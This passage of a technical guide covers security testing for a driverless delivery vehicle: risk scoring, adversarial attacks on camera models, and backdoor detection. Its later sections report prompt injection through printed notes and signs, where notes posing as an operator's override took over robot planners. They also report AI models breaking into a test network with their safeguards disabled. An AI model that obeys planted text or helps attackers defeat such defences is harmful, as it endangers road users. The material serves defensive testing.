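These scores rank the stickers first and the update last. In Breier and Hou's experience, many organisations act only on risks of 3 or more, so they would write no requirement for the update.

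Comparing attack paths directly can refine the order. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no more of any of the five factors. Covering the stop sign with a bin bag dominates putting stickers on it. It takes a minute, requires no skill and scores 1 point instead of 5, so the team should test a covered sign first. If the vehicle stops anyway because its map records the sign, it may also stop when the sign has stickers on it. But the five factors don't include how noticeable an attack is, and residents would probably report a bag sooner than a few stickers.

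### When one attack reaches the whole fleet

All three threats have severe impact because each could kill someone. The scale has no higher level for an attack that endangers people on every street the company serves. The update's financial and operational impact would be worse than the stickers', but this doesn't change the overall rating when the team uses the highest rating from the four categories.

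Suppose the operator has 500 vehicles. Stickers on one sign might affect 20 of them before someone cleans the sign, spoofing affects one, and a malicious update affects all 500. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10 for the stickers, 1 in 50 for spoofing and 1 in 100 for the update. The expected number of affected vehicles per year is then:

- stickers: 20 × 0.1 = 2
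- spoofing: 1 × 0.02 = 0.02
- update: 500 × 0.01 = 5

The update moves from last place to first. The probabilities are invented, but the update ranks above the stickers as long as its yearly probability exceeds 1 in 250.

Breier and Hou consider how far an attack's effects spread, without inventing probabilities. Their method covers attacks on a vehicle's electronic hardware, such as reading a secret key from a chip. They ask whether the result extends beyond the attacked unit or defeats a check that other protections depend on. If either is true and the impact is major or severe, the manufacturer must show by testing that the hardware resists the attack, however difficult the attack seems. For a severe attack confined to one vehicle, a documented evaluation is enough unless someone has published a comparable attack.

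The method excludes sensor spoofing and supply-chain attacks, but its reasoning applies well to them too. Researchers have published attacks similar to the stickers and the spoofing, so both would need tests. The update would need a test even if nobody had published a similar attack.

### Objections to the scores

The points stand for ordered categories, but adding them treats them as measured quantities. Raising the time an attack needs from one month to six adds 13 points, while raising the expertise it needs from a layman to a team of several experts adds only 8, so five extra months count as a bigger obstacle than the need for that team. Another of the standard's examples calculates risk as R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are the numbers assigned to the impact and feasibility categories. Under either method, a risk score of 4 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 2.

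Small changes in the scale can also decide what gets tested. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a version of the scale in which an attack that takes up to six months scores 10 instead of 17. The tampered update would then score 23 in total, which would raise its feasibility to low and its risk value to 3. An organisation with a threshold of 3 would have to act on it.

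In *RMF*, a framework for measuring risk to machine-learning models in driverless vehicles, Schröder and Breier (2024) concluded that no single value can represent an attacker's effort. They used four values and interpreted each separately. A team can do something similar by keeping the five factor scores beside the total. For example, the spoofing score of 18 includes 4 points for equipment, and those points would disappear if suitable equipment became an ordinary purchase.

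Feasibility ratings are also largely guesses. Breier and Hou cite a 2022 critique from the car industry that found the points method gave inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpreted "window of opportunity" very differently. Their own example is an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a chip while it checks whether its software is genuine. The first person to develop this attack might need six months, giving a total of 27, or very low feasibility. Someone who repeats the published method on their own vehicle scores 11, or high feasibility. A workshop employee scores 15 and a stranger 21, so the same attack can receive any of the four ratings depending on who carries it out.

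The ranking also depends on the choice of method. The simplest example in the standard considers only how the attacker reaches the target. It rates every network attack as high and every attack that requires physical access as very low. The tampered update would then have a risk value of 5. If the team counted the stickers as a physical attack, their value would be 2, which would reverse the original order.

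None of the methods in these examples accounts for whether the operator would notice the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) adds a factor for evading detection to the standard's risk formula, which ranks the stealthy attack above the conventional ones. Slow position spoofing would probably also rank higher with this factor, because it works by staying below the position filter's threshold.

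### The falling cost of attack

Even a good rating goes out of date. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* describes an attack that does not require knowledge of how the target vehicle behaves. Removing that requirement cut the total by 13 points, to 8, and raised feasibility from low to high. AI can similarly reduce the expertise an attacker needs. In April 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported a warning from the business secretary, Liz Kendall, that AI was starting to do work that "previously required rare expertise".

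*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the systems in the company's research division.

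GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, though without login details. One important Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent security updates, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much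 the models would help a human attacker.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

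For the delivery vehicle, AI help matters most for the tampered update, which begins with an intrusion into a company network. AI may help design stickers or plan a spoofing attack, but someone still has to visit the sign or follow the vehicle with a transmitter. If AI help cut the preparation for the update attack from six months to one and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 30 to 17 and the risk value would rise from 2 to 4. If the attack took less than a day and required only a proficient attacker, the total would be 10 and the risk value 5.

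The $168 figure makes the original six months hard to defend without evidence, but it does not justify the higher value on its own, because the operator may have staff who would notice an intruder, and breaking into a network is not the same as getting a false update signed. Each score should have a date and a reason so that the team knows when to revise it. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the design changes, when the team considers a new kind of attacker, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. The release of a much more capable AI model is another good reason to reopen one.

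### What ranking is for

Supporters of scoring can reply that a ranking only allocates test effort. If the team mistakenly ranks the stickers above the spoofing, it runs two sets of tests in the wrong order, and the test results then replace the guessed scores. On this view, scoring only has to work better than choosing tests at random or testing whatever interests the engineers most.

This is a good defence as long as low-ranked threats still receive some testing. If the team drops every threat below a threshold, it may never check the update server because of a guess. A team could reserve a fifth of its test days for threats below the threshold and test every severe threat that can reach the whole fleet, whatever its score.

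It also helps to rate threats as if untested defences were absent. A very low feasibility rating for the update depends on the operator's network and signing process being hard to defeat. Breier and Hou give no credit for a claim that a hardware protection is hard to defeat until the required evidence exists, and they do not count a description of the protection as evidence.

Military practice also keeps the analysis separate from the final decision. DoD (2025), the US Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, lets a system's owner adapt the standard list of protections but not skip steps in the process. The owner records each change, and a separate official considers those records and the test results before authorising the system.

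### Writing a requirement that a test can fail

The team can use risk values to choose which threat to examine, but a test also needs a requirement that specifies the attacker, their access, the test conditions, the forbidden effect and the highest rate at which that effect may occur. If the requirement is only "the vehicle shall resist tampering with road signs", the team and the manufacturer could disagree about whether any result meets it. The limits below are examples, and the operator would have to justify its own.

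| Part | Stickers on a stop sign | Slow position spoofing | Tampered model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with a substitute for the camera model and a week to prepare | A team that knows the general design of the position filter but not its settings, with a month to prepare | An outsider using a current AI model without safeguards, with a month to prepare |
| Access | May cover up to a fifth of the sign; cannot touch the vehicle | Can affect only the satellite signal, for up to two minutes at a time | Has a labelling contractor's login; does not have the signing key |
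| Conditions | Approaches at up to 10 m/s, by day and night, in dry and wet weather | Normal driving, including streets where LiDAR positioning is uncertain | A full copy of the update system, with its usual monitoring and staff |
| Forbidden effect | The vehicle crosses the stop line without stopping | Any wheel leaves the lane | A vehicle installs a model that the release team did not approve |
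| Allowed rate | At most 1 in 100 approaches for the most effective pattern found | At most 1 in 200 attacks for the most effective method found | None; a single success is a failure |

The first two requirements forbid certain behavior by the whole vehicle, so the vehicle passes if it stops at the line, even if the camera misreads the sign for half a second. The team should still record the misreading, because the next version of the software might not handle it as well.

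The allowed failure rate applies to the most effective attack, not to the average across attacks. Suppose the team tries ten sticker patterns in 100 approaches each. Nine never work, and the tenth makes the vehicle miss the stop in 30 approaches. The average failure rate is 3 per cent, but an attacker who finds the tenth pattern would use it every time and succeed in 30 per cent of approaches. The allowed rate also applies only when an attack is under way, so it can be higher than the accident rate in ordinary driving. Demonstrating a lower rate would take more trials.

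The spoofing test needs an independent measurement of the vehicle's position, because the attack corrupts the vehicle's own estimate. It must also include streets where LiDAR positioning is uncertain, because a test on one well-mapped road could miss the periods when the filter is vulnerable.

The update requirement allows no failures because one successful attack could reach all 500 vehicles. The operator can reduce that number by sending each new model to five vehicles first. At the 1 in 100 chance assumed earlier, the expected number of affected vehicles would fall from 5 to 0.05 a year if the operator noticed the problem before sending the model to the rest. A backdoor could easily go unnoticed at this stage. The requirement also doesn't cover a model that the release team approves without knowing that someone poisoned its training data. That case needs a separate requirement.

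A vehicle that never drives would meet the first two requirements, so each also needs a limit on what the defence may do when there is no attack, such as no more than one needless stop in 1,000 hours of driving. Without that limit, the manufacturer could pass the spoofing test by making the vehicle stop whenever its satellite and LiDAR positions differ slightly, and anyone with a cheap jammer might then be able to stop the deliveries.

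## Testing the machine-learning models

The stop-sign requirement sets a failure rate for the most effective pattern found, so the team has to search for that pattern. The team starts by attacking the camera's model alone, on a computer, where it can try thousands of patterns before printing one. Later tests of the whole vehicle show whether fooling the model has any dangerous effect.

A test of one model can follow this order:

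1. Fix the exact version that will run in the vehicle, including any conversion to smaller numbers, and take the attacker's permitted changes from the threat model.
2. Measure the model's errors with no attack.
3. Attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, adding steps until the results stop getting worse.
4. Attack it using only its inputs and outputs.
5. If the model has a defence, design an attack to beat that defence.
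6. Print the best patterns and photograph them at the distances, angles and light levels the vehicle will meet.
7. Check the training data and the model for backdoors.
8. Report the worst result for each type of attacker, and keep the successful inputs to rerun on every new version.

### Projected gradient descent

A model's loss is a number that rises as its output gets further from the correct answer. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it:

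find the change δ that maximises loss(model(x + δ), y), with every part of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An image has far too many pixels for anyone to try every combination. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box method, uses the gradient instead, which is the slope of the loss for each pixel:

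1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved further than ε, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera detector reports a pedestrian when its score is at least 0.5, and the score depends on only two pixels. If the attacker changes their brightness by u and v, the score is

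score = 0.60 + 2u + 0.5v + 50uv

The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack pushes the score down. The slope of the score is 2 + 50v for the first pixel and 0.5 + 50u for the second. With a limit of 0.05 and a step of 0.02, PGD gives:

| Steps taken | u | v | Score | Slope for u | Slope for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.52 | 2 | −1.5 |
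| 3 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.46 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.05 | +0.04 | 0.42 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.40 | 4.5 | −2 |

Both slopes are positive at the start, so the attack darkens both pixels. After one step the slope for the second pixel is negative, so the attack begins to brighten it. The third step would take u to −0.06, but the projection brings it back to −0.05. The score is now below 0.5, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

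A cruder attack makes the whole permitted change in one step. Here it would darken both pixels by 0.05 and leave the score unchanged at 0.60. A tester who tried only this attack, or who stopped PGD after two steps, would wrongly record the detector as robust.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an Audi Q8 test car to compare one-step and ten-step attacks on models that predict the car's path. The models' input is 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, the error at the end of the predicted path was below 0.08 metres. The one-step attack increased it by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, and the ten-step attack, with the same limit on changes to the input, increased it by up to about 8 metres.

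The predictions did not control the car, and the attack changed the 97 numbers directly, which nobody at the roadside could do. It also allowed the same change of 0.05 to speeds, lengths and headings alike. The experiment is better evidence for using more steps than for how dangerous such an attack would be on a road.

### Making a patch survive printing

Because a printed patch has to work from many viewpoints, attackers optimise its average effect over all of them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, express this as finding the patch δ that minimises

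E[L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y)] + λ × TV(δ)

The function A pastes the patch into image x after transforming it by t, such as a rotation or a change of size. L is typically the confidence of the detector f that it has detected the person the attacker wants to hide, so a lower value is better for the attacker. E is the average over many images and transformations. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this term. The term favours smooth patterns, which lose less when a printer or a distant camera blurs fine detail.

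Suppose one patch cuts the pedestrian's score to 0.1 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.7 from two other angles, for an average of 0.5. Another patch gives 0.4 from all three angles. The optimiser selects the second patch, which hides the pedestrian in every view, because its average is lower.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of averaging over several images, using signs designed to mislead a drone choosing a rooftop to land on. Signs optimised for a single image worked 84 per cent of the time on that image and 48 per cent on new ones. Signs optimised over several images worked 73 per cent of the time on those images and 71 per cent on new ones. Testing a sign on the images used to design it can therefore overstate the danger.

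Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and under five light levels. The patches became less effective with distance and in brighter light. The defences they tested did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, which is where a vehicle approaching a pedestrian would usually be. The delivery vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, which is farther than any distance they tested, so its own test would have to cover 10 to 30 metres.

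### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs cannot compute its gradients, but can make random changes to an image and keep those that lower the model's score for the correct answer. The Square attack does this by changing square blocks of pixels. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final answer, not its scores. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the model's answer wrong.

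These methods need many queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports tests of Square and HopSkipJump on a defended malware detector. Square used 2,847 queries on average and succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time, while HopSkipJump used 1,923 and succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time. At one query per processing cycle, 2,847 queries would take nearly five minutes on the delivery vehicle. An attacker could easily make that many queries on a bought or stolen copy of the detector, but would find it hard to do so while watching the vehicle drive past.

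The alternative is to run PGD on a substitute model and test the resulting input on the real one. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) used this method against 13 models that answer questions about images of physical scenes. One attack ran 300 PGD steps on three public image models and sent no queries to the targets. The targets answered wrongly 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32.9 per cent with no attack. Another attack used a generator trained in advance, which produced each altered image in under a second. With this attack, the error rate was 49.9 per cent.

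When measuring an attack's success, the tester has to subtract the errors that happen anyway. A patch-like attack in the same study had a reported success rate of 33.0 per cent, which is almost exactly the error rate without an attack.

### How weak tests make defences look strong

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) refers to more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The original tests missed this mainly because they were inadequate. Results from projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks depend heavily on the settings, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out, and a defence can also stop the attack from working without making the model any safer.

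If an engineer rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the detector receives the image, PGD can fail even though the detector is still vulnerable. Researchers call this gradient masking. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change leaves it at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so an attack can still change the detector's input. Random queries may find the weakness because they don't use the gradient.

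An adaptive attack can get around the rounding by calculating the score with the rounding step in place and the gradient as if the step did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation works well on filters such as blurring and JPEG compression, which change a clean image only slightly. It works much worse on filters built from diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then generate a cleaned version of it. Testing those filters requires an attack that follows the gradient through every stage of the cleaning and averages over the randomness in the process.

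The measured robustness of diffusion filters has fallen as attacks have improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that their robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, was about 47 per cent in a test with full gradients. It was 16.8 per cent in another test that held the filter's random choices fixed, although few real attackers could do that. In *TARO* (2026), an attack that used smooth, large-scale changes reduced the robust accuracy of two diffusion filters to 0.0 per cent. The filter proposed in the same paper kept 90.1 per cent, but its designers ran the test themselves, on a benchmark of very small photographs.

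Testing only against a fixed set of old attacks produces similar false confidence. In *IAP* (2025), six defences limited a well-known older patch to success rates between 0 and 47 per cent, but a new, less conspicuous patch evaded all six. In *SpaNN* (2025), two patch detectors performed much worse against an adaptive attack than their designers had reported, even though the attack had been optimised against a different defence.

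Some defences hold up better. *DisPatch* (2025) tests a diffusion filter for adversarial patches against patches optimised both to fool the detector and to evade the filter. Patches that were better at evading the filter were worse at fooling the detector. With the filter in place, detection scores stayed above 84 per cent at the setting described in the paper. An outside team might still find patches that balance the two aims better.

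A results table can show that a test was weak. This invented one is for a pedestrian detector protected by a filter:

| Attack | Permitted change per pixel | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.03 | 9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.06 | 7% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1 | 40% |
| Random queries | 0.03 | 31% |

Doubling the permitted change should never reduce the number of misses, because the attacker can still use any of the smaller changes. With a permitted change of 1, the attacker could replace the whole image with an empty road, so the detector should miss every pedestrian. The query attack also causes more misses than PGD, although it uses less information. All these results suggest hidden gradients. Nobody ran PGD with more steps or designed an attack for the filter, so the table lacks those results too.

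Gradients can be hidden by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested undefended models that classify marks on ballots, and found zero gradients and attack success rates that did not rise steadily as larger changes were allowed. The cause was the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic when a model was extremely confident. In the malware study, by contrast, gradient attacks did better than the other attacks, as expected, succeeding 31 to 37 per cent of the time compared with 19 to 32 per cent.

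Automation can remove some of the tester's discretion. AutoAttack, released in 2020, combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't adapt to an unusual filter.

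AI agents can now do part of that adaptation. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, the best agent broke 21 per cent of real research defences. A later version reports 37 per cent for a group of agents working together, and 87 per cent on simplified exercises. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack methods for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes that the minimum test for any defence should be a search for new attacks by such agents. That seems reasonable for a camera model as well, since an attacker can rent the same agents.

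### What each defence guarantees

The three main kinds of defence offer different assurances:

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing formal; tests show resistance to the kinds of attack used in training | Much more training, and often some accuracy on ordinary images |
| Input filtering | Nothing formal; it may remove attacks that look unusual | Extra processing for every frame, and possible damage to clean images |
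| Certified bounds | For a given image, no change within a stated limit can alter the answer | Many runs of the model per frame, and a narrow limit |

In adversarial training, engineers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. If each training image needs a ten-step PGD attack, training takes about 11 times as much computation. The engineers also have to recompute the attacks as the model changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) draws this lesson from years of work on image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Even when done properly, adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change used in training.

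A model trained to resist small pixel changes may still miss a pedestrian with an adversarial patch. Vassilev warns that an organisation cannot maximise both accuracy and robustness, so it has to choose a balance. For the delivery vehicle, the team should measure how often the model misses ordinary pedestrians before and after this training, because the vehicle will meet far more of them than attackers.

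Filtering requires no retraining, and some filters work well against attacks not designed to evade them. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences, mostly filters, with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. The attacks reduced the detectors' average precision for people to 31 per cent. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 77 per cent on average and 56 per cent in its worst case. Another filter, PAD, did almost as well on average but took about 30 seconds per image. NutNet took about 70 milliseconds. On similar hardware, that would leave the delivery vehicle only about 30 milliseconds of each cycle for everything else.

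The same study found that adaptive attacks could get past many of these defences. It also found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches was a poor predictor of how well it stopped attacks. The filter that located patches best did not leave the fewest successful attacks, so testers can't judge a filter's protection from the supplier's patch detection rate.

A certified bound is a mathematical proof about one image. In randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

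R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. That covers a change of 0.0058 to each of 10,000 pixels. A sticker that changes the same 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of 50, so the certificate doesn't apply to it.

The vehicle can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 noisy copies per frame, the vehicle's computer would have to process 10,000 images a second.

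Other certificates cover patches, and one way to obtain them is to hide part of the image at a time and run the model on the rest. If one of the masks is certain to cover the whole patch, at least one result is free of the attacker's influence. According to Zheng and colleagues, certified patch defences depend on assumptions about the number and size of the patches. For the stop sign, the certificate would have to allow for stickers covering a fifth of the sign. The proof software can also be wrong, and Talluri describes a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

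None of these defences removes the need for attack tests. A certificate comes closest, but only within its stated limit.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

The attacks described so far target a model that has not been tampered with. If someone has poisoned the training data or altered the model file, the tester has to look for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

Provenance checks come first because they take little effort. Vassilev recommends recording the source of each dataset and model with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash shows that the file is the same one the supplier released, but not whether the supplier's version was clean. For example, a file of false labels from a dishonest contractor would still have a valid hash.

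Inspecting the data directly has limits too. Vassilev estimates that poisoning about 0.001 per cent of the data can cause failures in generative models. If the same share were enough for a pedestrian detector, an attacker would need to poison only ten images in a million. Software can pick out unusual images, but not poisoned ones that closely resemble genuine ones. Scanning a model file may find malicious code, but inspecting the parameters alone doesn't show how the model will behave.

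Trigger search tests a model's behaviour. For each possible answer, the tester looks for the smallest pattern that produces that answer when added to many different images. The calculation resembles patch optimisation with a penalty for size. Suppose a road-sign classifier can be made to give most labels to other signs by adding a pattern of 300 to 400 pixels, but a speed-limit label takes only 30. The speed-limit label deserves investigation, because a pattern that small may be a planted trigger.

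The search may not find the attacker's own trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes stand-in triggers, which differ from the planted one but still activate the backdoor. If engineers retrain the model to ignore a stand-in, the original trigger may still work. The search also covers only the kinds of pattern it can represent, so a search for small coloured squares could miss a backdoor triggered by a particular bag or by two objects appearing together.

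In behaviour comparison, testers run two models on the same images and examine the cases where the outputs differ. The second model could come from a different supplier, or the team could train it on data they have checked themselves. Comparing the detector before and after conversion to 8-bit numbers would help to expose a backdoor that activates only after conversion. But two models trained on the same poisoned images may give the same wrong answer, and the outputs of clean models often differ, so someone has to review many harmless cases.

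A clean test result can't prove that a model has no backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one street image in 100,000, a test set of 20,000 images has only an 18 per cent chance of containing it, and one missed pedestrian would look like an ordinary error. Testing more images helps with triggers that occur naturally, but an attacker can choose one that never does. The team should therefore report which triggers it searched for and which comparisons it made. It also has to rely on controlling who can change the data and the model.

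### Models that combine images and text

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and replies in text. The delivery vehicle doesn't have one, but its operator might add one to interpret roadworks or an unusual obstacle. Such a model can misjudge the scene like any other detector, and it can also treat words in its input as instructions.

Lou and colleagues built an open platform for testing these models. They ran 12 attacks on 832 questions about driving, robot arms and other physical tasks. The most effective attack added a false instruction to the written request, which raised the error rate from 32.9 to 64.8 per cent. The error rate reached 54.6 per cent under the best attack on the image alone, and 49.4 per cent when the attack supplied an extra image containing misleading text.

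Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the added instruction succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time against a model with 9 billion parameters and 64.3 per cent against one with 122 billion. In a smaller test, letting a model reason at length before answering raised the attack's success rate from 55 to 67 per cent. A filter that rewrites the request cut the success rate of added instructions from 65.6 to 43.9 per cent on average, but no filter helped consistently against every type of attack.

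These are digital tests on single images. A roadside attacker can't edit the vehicle's written request or insert an extra image, so the highest figures apply to someone who already has access to the software. It is much easier to write a message where the camera will see it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this by placing printed notes beside fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets in a robot's workspace. They gave photographs of the scene to three models that plan a robot arm's movements. The attack notes changed the plan as intended 27.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. The 5,670 trials included controls with a harmless note, which never changed the plan in that way.

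The wording made a large difference. Ordinary labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked, while a note presented as an operator's override worked 80 per cent of the time on average. In nearly every successful attack, the model's written explanation mentioned the note, so the model had detected the text and followed it. Giving the robot a more explicit sorting rule made the attacks more successful, apparently because the notes then had a rule to replace.

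Burbano and colleagues tested computer-optimised signs on photographs from a small robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. With a printed sign in view, GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent without one. A second model, InternVL, did so in 42 to 54 per cent, up from 17 per cent. In simulated flights, a sign diverted a drone to a debris-covered rooftop in 92 per cent of runs.

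Some handwritten signs failed until the researchers changed the colours, and signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked. A tester therefore learns very little from one plain sign in English. The models in both studies are older than the best available in late 2026, so an operator needs to repeat the tests on the model it intends to use. Attackers can also use text to target availability. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for too long.

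Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o and almost zero for the others. Asking the model to check its plan in a separate query reduced it to 4.1 per cent or less. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack, but a delivery vehicle using this defence couldn't read road signs or road workers' directions. It would be safer to let the model's output make the vehicle more cautious, for example by slowing it down, but never cancel a stop that the obstacle sensors require.

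### Test software

A team can run these attacks with existing tools instead of writing its own. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM created, provides attacks and defences for many kinds of model. Microsoft's Counterfit runs security assessments of machine-learning models. Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are for language models, so they suit the text side of a vision-language model better than a pedestrian detector. Talluri's open-source framework, published in 2026, includes more than 50 attacks and checks for hidden gradients before starting the ones that need the most computation. In his tests on leading models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average, which is a good reason to choose a tool that reports both. Lou and colleagues' platform is the newest option for models that combine images and text, and Zheng and colleagues have released 94,000 patched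 images for testing detectors.

Before choosing a tool, the team should check the date of its last release and whether it runs with the model's current software, because research code quickly becomes outdated. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences that had public code, but could get the code working for only 46. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions. The team should store its own test software with the results so that it can repeat the same attacks on the next version of the detector.

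## Testing the whole system in simulation, in the laboratory and on a track

Model tests give the team a set of patterns that fool the camera's detector, and a success rate for each. But the stop-sign requirement is about whether the vehicle crosses the line, and the team has to run the detector together with the tracker, planner and brakes to find that out.

Researchers often skip tests of the whole system. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks on, and defences for, the AI in driverless vehicles, and found that 74.6 per cent of the work tested only the component under attack. For camera object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4 per cent included a test of the whole system. By contrast, an earlier review of drone security found that every attack study included such a test.

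Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded any study that never ran the vehicle's own driving system. That rule removed many papers, including the only two they had found on driverless ships, so their evidence of system-level failures comes entirely from road vehicles and drones.

### Stop-sign attacks in a closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it senses next. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used one to test three published attacks that hide stop signs. The researchers printed the altered signs, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then applied those detection rates in a simulated vehicle with a tracker, a planner and speed control.

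The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but none of the attacks made the vehicle cross the stop line at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). Much of the 71.2 per cent came from distances beyond 20 metres, where that detector almost never found a normal sign either. The attacks were weak at the closer distances that determined whether the vehicle stopped. At 30 mph the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time.

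The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the vehicle. They optimised each pattern only for distances from which the vehicle could still stop and at which the detector could normally see the sign. They also accounted for the fact that a sign looks small for most of an approach and grows quickly at the end, so the number of frames at apparent size s is proportional to 1/s². With both changes, the share of runs in which the vehicle crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one attack at 25 mph, the success rate against the detector rose only from 71.2 to 87.8 per cent, but the share of runs in which the vehicle crossed the line rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

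The original result of zero also depended on the vehicle's settings. In further tests at 35 mph with different trackers and braking rates, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average. All the violations occurred with gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², and none at 6 m/s². An older attack, in which a printed shirt hides the pedestrian wearing it, caused collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs before the redesign and 82 per cent after it. A team therefore can't dismiss a published attack just because its designers tested it only on a detector.

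Shen, Wang and colleagues tried three stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Two of the attacks never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph (16 km/h), the lowest speed tested. A slower vehicle spends more frames near the sign, which gave the tracker time to drop the sign.

### Attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks of this kind on cars on sale in the United States. They used four of the following five models, without revealing which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

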